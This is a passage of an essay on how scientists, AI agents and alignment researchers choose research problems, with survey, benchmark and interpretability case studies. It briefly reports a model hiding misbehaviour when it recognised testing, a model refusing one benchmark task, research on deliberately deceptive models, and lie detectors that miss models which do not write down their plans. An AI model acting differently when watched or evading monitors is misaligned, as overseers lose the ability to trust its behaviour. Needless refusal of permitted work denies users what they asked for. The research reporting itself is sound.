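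These results look very different from those of the surveys in which agricultural scientists rated importance to society second out of 21 criteria. But everyone who took those surveys was asked about society, whereas researchers writing a short conference paper have to choose what will persuade the reviewers. Someone who took up speech recognition to help deaf people might write only about accuracy. The papers are therefore better evidence of which reasons the field accepts than of why researchers chose their problems.

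Another limitation is that the results depend on the judgment of the readers, who agreed well on whether a paper discussed social needs but only moderately on which values it contained. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) uses software to look for values in many more papers. Birhane and colleagues had found that simple automatic methods missed values expressed subtly. The 2025 study leaves to future research whether values vary with funding or seniority, which would help explain why researchers emphasize them.

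The share of sampled papers with at least one author employed by a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. If funding is also counted, 79% of the later papers had ties to a company and 81% had ties to a university. The companies didn't necessarily choose the topics, since some of them gave their researchers considerable freedom. The sample may also exaggerate companies' share of the field if papers about large, expensive models attract more citations.

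### The hardware lottery

Researchers also tend to choose methods that run well on the computers they have. Hooker calls it a hardware lottery when an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Suppose one method needs 100 units of calculation and another needs only 50, but existing chips perform the second method's calculations at a tenth of the speed. The second method would take five times as long to run, so most researchers would give up on it.

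Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce the network's errors. The first paper on backpropagation dates from 1963, but it took about four decades for researchers to find hardware that suited deep networks. These networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications, many of which can be done at the same time. Ordinary processors, however, handled instructions largely one after another and wasted time moving data to and from memory.

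In the 2000s, researchers began to use graphics chips for neural networks. Engineers had designed the chips for video games and animation, which, like neural networks, require many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

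Software also affected what researchers worked on. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, languages that were good for writing logical rules but awkward for building neural networks. Students who preferred neural networks had to start by working around their colleagues' everyday tools.

This history is strong evidence that hardware delayed neural networks, but weaker evidence of a lottery. AlexNet also needed ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, so faster chips alone might have achieved much less ten years earlier. And we remember neural networks because they eventually worked. Many other ideas ran badly on 1980s computers, and most of them might have failed on any machine.

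Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done with different hardware. She discusses capsule networks, a newer design intended to help programs recognize objects from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips that most researchers now use. They may be a good idea that lacks suitable hardware, or they may be less useful than their inventors hoped.

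A funder with more applicants than places on a new kind of computer could choose among them by lot and later compare the problems the winners and losers worked on. That would show whether hardware changes researchers' choices, much as the agreements on engineered mice did for biology. The lottery wouldn't show whether better ideas had lost. To test that, before a new chip arrives, researchers could list promising methods that current chips run badly, then count how many succeed on the new one. Making the list in advance would keep them from remembering only the methods that succeeded. Developing a custom chip for the test would be expensive, since Hooker puts the cost at $30 million to $80 million.

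### After the move to large language models

The papers Birhane and colleagues analyzed end in 2019, Koch and colleagues' dataset figures in 2020, and Koch and Peterson's publication counts in 2018. Since then, large language models have become central to the field, and a single model can do many tasks that used to have their own specialists and benchmarks. This could have narrowed research further, by drawing researchers to the same kind of model, or broadened it, by letting them attempt problems they couldn't before.

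Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks are to blame for the field's habits. In the interviews collected in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Max Welling called for solid benchmarks but wanted to move beyond the simplistic measures common in universities. Kyunghyun Cho thought researchers could evaluate their work much better if they stopped trying to publish as many papers as possible. Andrew Gordon Wilson defended benchmarks, arguing that striking results on a test everyone understood were needed to overcome the stigma around deep learning.

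Benchmarks can help new methods gain ground on established ones, as Wilson points out. They helped statistical models against rule-based ones in the 1980s and neural networks against their rivals in 2012. But they may help a new method only once it is clearly better, and not during the years when it is still being developed and performs worse. *Position* (2026) argues that the field still often judges work by benchmark numbers or by mathematical guarantees in idealized settings, and that it should value ideas instead. The paper does not measure what researchers study.

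*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar machine learning papers are to one another. It covered 11,566 papers from 2026 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. A language model compared summaries of each paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan with those of the most similar papers in the same area. Rare similarities counted for more. By this measure, a typical paper shared only 11% to 14% of its content with the papers most like it.

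So the details of researchers' work differed quite a lot, even within the same area. This doesn't rule out a monoculture, because a thousand papers can follow different plans and all depend on the same kind of model. We also have no comparable figure for earlier years, so we can't tell whether research has become more or less varied.

### Whether AI systems choose well

Zhong and colleagues mainly tested whether AI agents would choose the same research as people. They gave agents the literature up to the end of 2025 and asked them to write proposals, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers published between January and August 2026. The ideas in the proposals matched those in the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another, and the earlier work the proposals cited matched 26% as well.

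The agents were much better at finding the problems people worked on than the approaches they took. Their proposals could also be very repetitive. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was given only the general area, 13% to 19% of the content of its proposals was distinct from that of similar proposals, compared with 84% to 88% for the human papers. Assigning the agents topics and showing them earlier proposals raised the model's share to between 52% and 63%, which suggests that much of the repetition came from letting the model choose its own topic.

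An agent could propose something better that nobody has thought of, so similarity to published papers is an imperfect measure of how well it chooses. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that resembled no human paper received the lowest ratings. But the human authors had some advantages. Those who published in August could have read papers from the spring, which the agents could not, and published papers describe projects that had already worked. Several of the six models were also small and cheap, and the strongest models might do better.

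AI systems have done better when someone else has chosen the problem. *Tastybench* divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested only tactical taste. They wrote eight machine learning tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, and measured how well AI models and human experts chose experiments and learned from the results. The same AI assistant wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill mattered less.

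Each participant could use one powerful chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, with at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. A model that took 20 hours to match the best expert's 40-hour score counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over several attempts against the best human attempt. The model's runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the human attempts.

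The range is wide because results varied widely between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. Every task also came with a quick, reliable score, which researchers often don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The humans did not attempt this harder version, so we don't know how much it would have slowed them down.

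TasteVal therefore measures something narrower than problem choice. A model could be excellent at finding the best training data but unable to judge whether the field needs better training data. Even within the tasks, the models relied on familiar ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model classify 540 of their final submissions. It found no components that were new to the literature in these or in the human experts' submissions, so tasks with a fixed goal and 40 hours of computing may give little reason to invent anything.

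## Is AI alignment research likely to differ?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It includes training methods, tests for dangerous behaviour and attempts to understand what happens inside a model. Many alignment researchers believe that failure could be catastrophic and that time is short, so we might expect them to care more than other scientists about whether a problem matters and less about citations.

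There is little direct evidence on whether alignment researchers choose problems differently from other scientists. Surveys have asked them what the field should work on, and reviews have counted its papers, but neither shows why anyone chose a particular project. Most of these surveys and reviews also cover AI safety in general, including risks such as misuse and model theft, rather than alignment alone.

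### What researchers say the field needs

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the online forum LessWrong. Respondents were most excited about evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, and about interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. They were least excited about theory. They also thought the field was not on track to solve alignment and was neglecting many plausible approaches.

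Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favour evaluations and interpretability because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. But the survey didn't test this, and their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches that it expects most people to class as theory. Researchers may just think that evaluations and interpretability are the best of several inadequate options.

A year later, in *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security. The 53 who took part rated each area they knew from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The survey ranked the areas by the product of the two averages. Six of the top ten were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, while traditional machine learning theory ranked near the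 bottom.

This definition of tractability favours short projects with measurable results. The ranking is also fragile because few people rated each area. The top area, predicting which abilities will emerge as models grow, received three ratings for importance, all 5s. If one of those ratings had been a 2, the area's score would have fallen from 21.25 to 17, level with the 15th-ranked area. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialties, since O'Brien and colleagues asked them to rate only areas they knew.

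*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of attendees at a small conference for leaders in the field. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of the areas that most needed significantly more resources. Attendees could pick up to three of 14 options, so random choices would have given it at most 21%. It ranked tenth, behind advocacy and policy. But a researcher can think that technical research already gets a fair share of the money and still choose to work on it. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people who mostly shared one outlook and had given them essays to read beforehand.

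Hamming asked the chemists at lunch which problems were important, and then which problems they were working on. These surveys resemble his first question. To learn how alignment researchers choose problems, we also need to ask the second.

### What they work on

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback to train models, and 24% were about interpretability. None was mainly about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, although the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues later surveyed ranked every area of that subject in the top 30 of 105.

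Training on human feedback makes chatbots more useful to customers, so the companies had a commercial reason to study it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have less incentive to study interactions between AI systems. These incentives could explain the gap between the experts' priorities and the companies' papers, but expert opinion may have changed between the two studies, and companies don't publish all their research.

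*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* collects a year of papers and online posts from across the whole field and sorts them by research agenda. Each entry took about two hours. The table shows some of the review's counts.

| Agenda | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Attacking current models to find their weaknesses | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar interpretability tools | 44 |
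| Testing models' capabilities | 34 |
| Getting useful work safely from models that may be misaligned ("control") | 22 |
| Mathematical and philosophical foundations of agency | 10 |
| Having AI systems debate each other before a judge | 6 |
| "Pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems | 3 |

The agendas can change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to mid-2024, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 outputs on control from across the field in 2025. But the review says it mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about, so the publication filter applies here too. The number of outputs is also a poor measure of effort. The review lists three for pragmatic interpretability but estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work on it full-time.

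It is hard to say how much alignment research happens inside AI companies, because the answer depends mainly on whether making a commercial chatbot behave well counts as alignment research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, 90 of them (15%) at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Commenters thought the company figures were too low. The shallow review estimates that more than 500 people, most of them at AI companies, improve models' behaviour through further training. Adding 500 people to both the company figure and the total raises the companies' share to about 53%.

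Much of the money for alignment research outside companies comes from a few philanthropic funders. O'Brien and colleagues report that the largest, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), planned to spend $40 million on proposals in 21 areas of its choosing in 2025. It had already given $25 million for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks. These sums show the funder's priorities, but not whether researchers changed topic to get the money. The NIH's targeted calls mostly attracted scientists whose work was already close to the topic.

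### How two researchers describe good choices

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, argues that research taste is hard to learn because testing an idea often takes months. A researcher can get faster feedback by asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, or by seeing how an idea she has had turns out when other people try it.

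A researcher who asks a mentor could also pick up the mentor's mistakes. Olah recognizes this danger and suggests that researchers ask how their community's taste has been wrong in the last few years. He also thinks many researchers start on a problem more by circumstance than by deliberate choice and then find it hard to leave, so he suggests that every year or two they list what they would work on if they were starting from scratch. But he advises them not to force themselves to work on something that doesn't excite them, even if they think it is more important.

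Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is more suspicious of excitement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to start with how their work could help powerful AI go well, then find a task on today's models that would show whether they are making progress. They can explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit. Nanda's team noticed that interpretability researchers, including its own members, were strongly biased towards "fancy" methods that they found intellectually satisfying.

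These are stated reasons and advice, like Alon's and Hamming's. In this case, we can compare them with what the team did.

### The rise of sparse autoencoders

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for interpreting a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates as it processes text. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations **x** as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

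**x** ≈ **b** + *f*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>**d**<sub>*n*</sub>.

Each **d** is a pattern, each *f* is zero or a positive number that measures how strongly the pattern is present, and **b** is a constant. In a common version, training makes the following sum as small as possible:

(size of the error)² + *λ*(*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>).

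The second term pushes most of the *f*s to zero, and a larger *λ* strengthens this effect. Researchers hoped that each remaining pattern would match a concept people could recognize, such as a question mark or a harmful request.

Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, describes "enormous hype" around interpretability and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do basic science on them.

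Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so researchers couldn't check directly whether an autoencoder had found them. But they could measure its error for a given number of active patterns, and a design that improved this trade-off was a clear contribution. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such design. Nanda and colleagues later judged that relying on this measure had been a mistake, because it was unclear what a slightly smaller error meant for understanding a model.

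### The negative results

The team then tested whether sparse autoencoders could help with a task that people outside interpretability cared about, detecting when a user was asking a model for something harmful. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a weight for each activation and adds up the weighted activations.

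The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, disguised with tricks absent from the training prompts. The team expected a detector that used only a few of the autoencoder's patterns to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because it should have had less opportunity to learn irrelevant quirks of the training prompts.

The autoencoder detectors did worse than the linear probe. The probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors based on a single autoencoder pattern scored lower. Those with five or more patterns were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

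The autoencoders did help to find a flaw in the data. One of the best patterns for separating the two sets of prompts seemed to represent question marks, and the team realized that only the harmless prompts included questions. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. But the team thought it could have found the flaws with simpler methods.

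Smith and colleagues said that this experiment alone would not have made them change direction. Other groups had also reported disappointing results. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that surprisingly few negative results had appeared before. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same group says they "really wanted" the autoencoders to win and were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

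Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, though they didn't think everyone should stop working on them. Their team moved on to comparing models before and after further training, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason in writing before they answer.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the comments that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. If so, the experiment tested whether interpretability helps with this kind of detection, not whether autoencoders find real concepts. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that a perfect autoencoder should outperform a probe. This weakens the experiment as a test of the theory behind autoencoders, but it still shows that the probe, which takes less compute, did a useful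 job better.

In later work, Nanda and colleagues give an example of the research they now prefer, a study in which Anthropic's researchers examined why Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in their tests. The model had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When the researchers weakened this ability by subtracting a single pattern from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

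Other researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders and similar tools accounted for more outputs in the 2025 shallow review than any other interpretability agenda. Many of these projects must have started before the negative results came out, and some of the papers may be criticisms, so a simple count could overstate enthusiasm for the method. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

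Several influences seen in other fields probably helped make sparse autoencoders popular, though nobody has measured them here. The standard trade-off gave researchers a score to improve, much as benchmarks do. Google DeepMind also released its autoencoders, which made new projects more doable, just as cancer laboratories helped newcomers by sending out their probes. The team's new topics still drew on its knowledge of how to examine a language model's internals, so its pivot may have been fairly small.

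### Why alignment might be different

The arguments below apply findings from other fields to alignment, so they are inferences, not measurements.

Alignment researchers often say they want to reduce the risks from AI, but this alone doesn't set them apart, since agricultural scientists also rated importance to society highly. Some alignment researchers also ask how neglected a problem is, which could change how they divide themselves among problems. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two approaches, the pursuit of credit could leave the weaker approach one person short. A researcher who asked how much she would add, given what everyone else was doing, would join the weaker approach.

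To do this, she has to know what everyone else is doing, and the shallow reviews give her a rough idea. She also has to judge each approach's prospects, which her colleagues may all misjudge in the same way. Berg and colleagues' respondents thought the field was overlooking plausible approaches but still preferred the popular ones, so concern about neglect had evidently not spread researchers across the different approaches.

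A commenter on Nanda's post argued that reasoning about impact could steer people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. Nanda and colleagues accept that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but think too many people already do, because researchers find curiosity-driven work most appealing.

Most alignment researchers are also new to the field. In Berg and colleagues' sample, most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. They have less specialized experience to lose by changing topic, and younger biomedical researchers are more likely to build on recent ideas. But they also have little job security, and longer grants did not make untenured professors more willing to take risks. One respondent to the 2026 leaders' survey thought that most AI safety fellowships in effect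 served as internships for AI companies. Someone with a few months to impress an employer has good reason to choose a project that will produce a clear result. Inexperience may therefore make alignment researchers quicker to change topic but no more likely to choose risky projects.

Publishing online could weaken the publication filter. Smith and colleagues posted their results as short notes that they didn't think suited a paper, and the forum's moderators promoted the post partly because it reported a failure. In Rzhetsky and colleagues' simulations, publishing failed experiments substantially sped up discovery. But people still have to write up their failures. Another commenter thanked Nanda for explaining his change of direction because most people "pivot quietly".

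Urgency could encourage researchers to abandon failing projects sooner. Half the respondents to the 2026 leaders' survey thought there was at least an even chance that by 2033 AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Nanda's team aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. In the earlier example based on biomedical citations, recognizing failure after two weeks instead of three months would lower the chance of success a risky project needs from 44% to 11%.

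This helps only with projects that show early signs of failure. A mathematical theory of agency might look hopeless for years and then succeed, so a researcher who expects to have little time may never start it. Urgency could therefore encourage risky experiments while discouraging risky theory.

### Why the usual pressures might apply

A field with few funders is likely to be sensitive to their judgment. A biologist whom the NIH turns down can apply to a charity or another agency, whereas an alignment researcher outside a company may have only two or three realistic options. She might propose what she thinks the main funder wants, as some scientists do when they expect reviewers to dislike risk. But a funder that decides to support unpopular ideas can change a small field quickly. Open Philanthropy, for example, helped pay for early work on AI control at the non-profit Redwood Research.

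In Aghion and colleagues' model, companies gain most from directing research when it is close to a product. Research on training chatbots to follow instructions is very close to a product, so companies are likely to direct it more than basic research on how models work. The large share of company papers on human feedback is consistent with this, though researchers may also have chosen the subject because they thought human feedback was the best way to make models safe.

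Access to models probably also affects what researchers study. They can't examine a model's activations if they can use it only through a chat window, so outsiders tend to study models that anyone can download. Even Nanda's team found that looking inside Google's large Gemini 2.5 Pro took a lot of resources, and in one investigation they began by reading the model's written reasoning, which turned out to be enough. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities partly because it doesn't require the largest models and readily produces papers. Biologists similarly favour genes that their laboratories can study, but no one has estimated how much access explains alignment researchers' choices.

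Alignment researchers are also drawn to tasks they can measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that experts agreed most on five areas, all concerning evaluation, monitoring or detection. A measurable task can expose a bad idea, as the harmful-prompt experiment did, or reward meaningless progress, as the autoencoder trade-off did. Nanda and colleagues warn that their own preferred tasks could mislead researchers in the same way. A lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write about their plan to lie, but miss any model that doesn't write its plan down.

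Finally, a few people may have a lot of influence. Dan Hendrycks and others had long criticized ambitious interpretability, and one commenter on Nanda's post blamed its popularity on excessive deference to admired researchers. Berg and colleagues' respondents predicted very accurately which directions their colleagues would favour, as we would expect if they had learned their tastes from one another. But they may instead have read the same papers and independently reached the same conclusions. The herding experiment proposed earlier could help distinguish between these explanations.

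### What would settle the question

The most useful data would compare alignment researchers with machine learning researchers of similar age, experience and employer. Otherwise, a young, fast-changing field could look different simply because its researchers are young.

The negative results on sparse autoencoders offer a natural experiment. Someone could measure how far researchers who had published on autoencoders changed topics over the following two years, and compare them with machine learning researchers whose favourite method had also performed worse than a simpler one. If concern about impact affects which problems researchers choose, the alignment researchers should have moved on from the method sooner, including those who could easily have published another autoencoder paper.

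Funders could release anonymized applications, including rejected ones, so that others could estimate how much money it takes to attract an alignment researcher to an unfamiliar topic. Fellowship programmes could randomly assign some fellows to mentors they would be happy to work with, then check whose problems the fellows were studying three years later. The programmes could also ask each fellow, before starting a project, to write down why she chose it, and keep these records even when the project fails.
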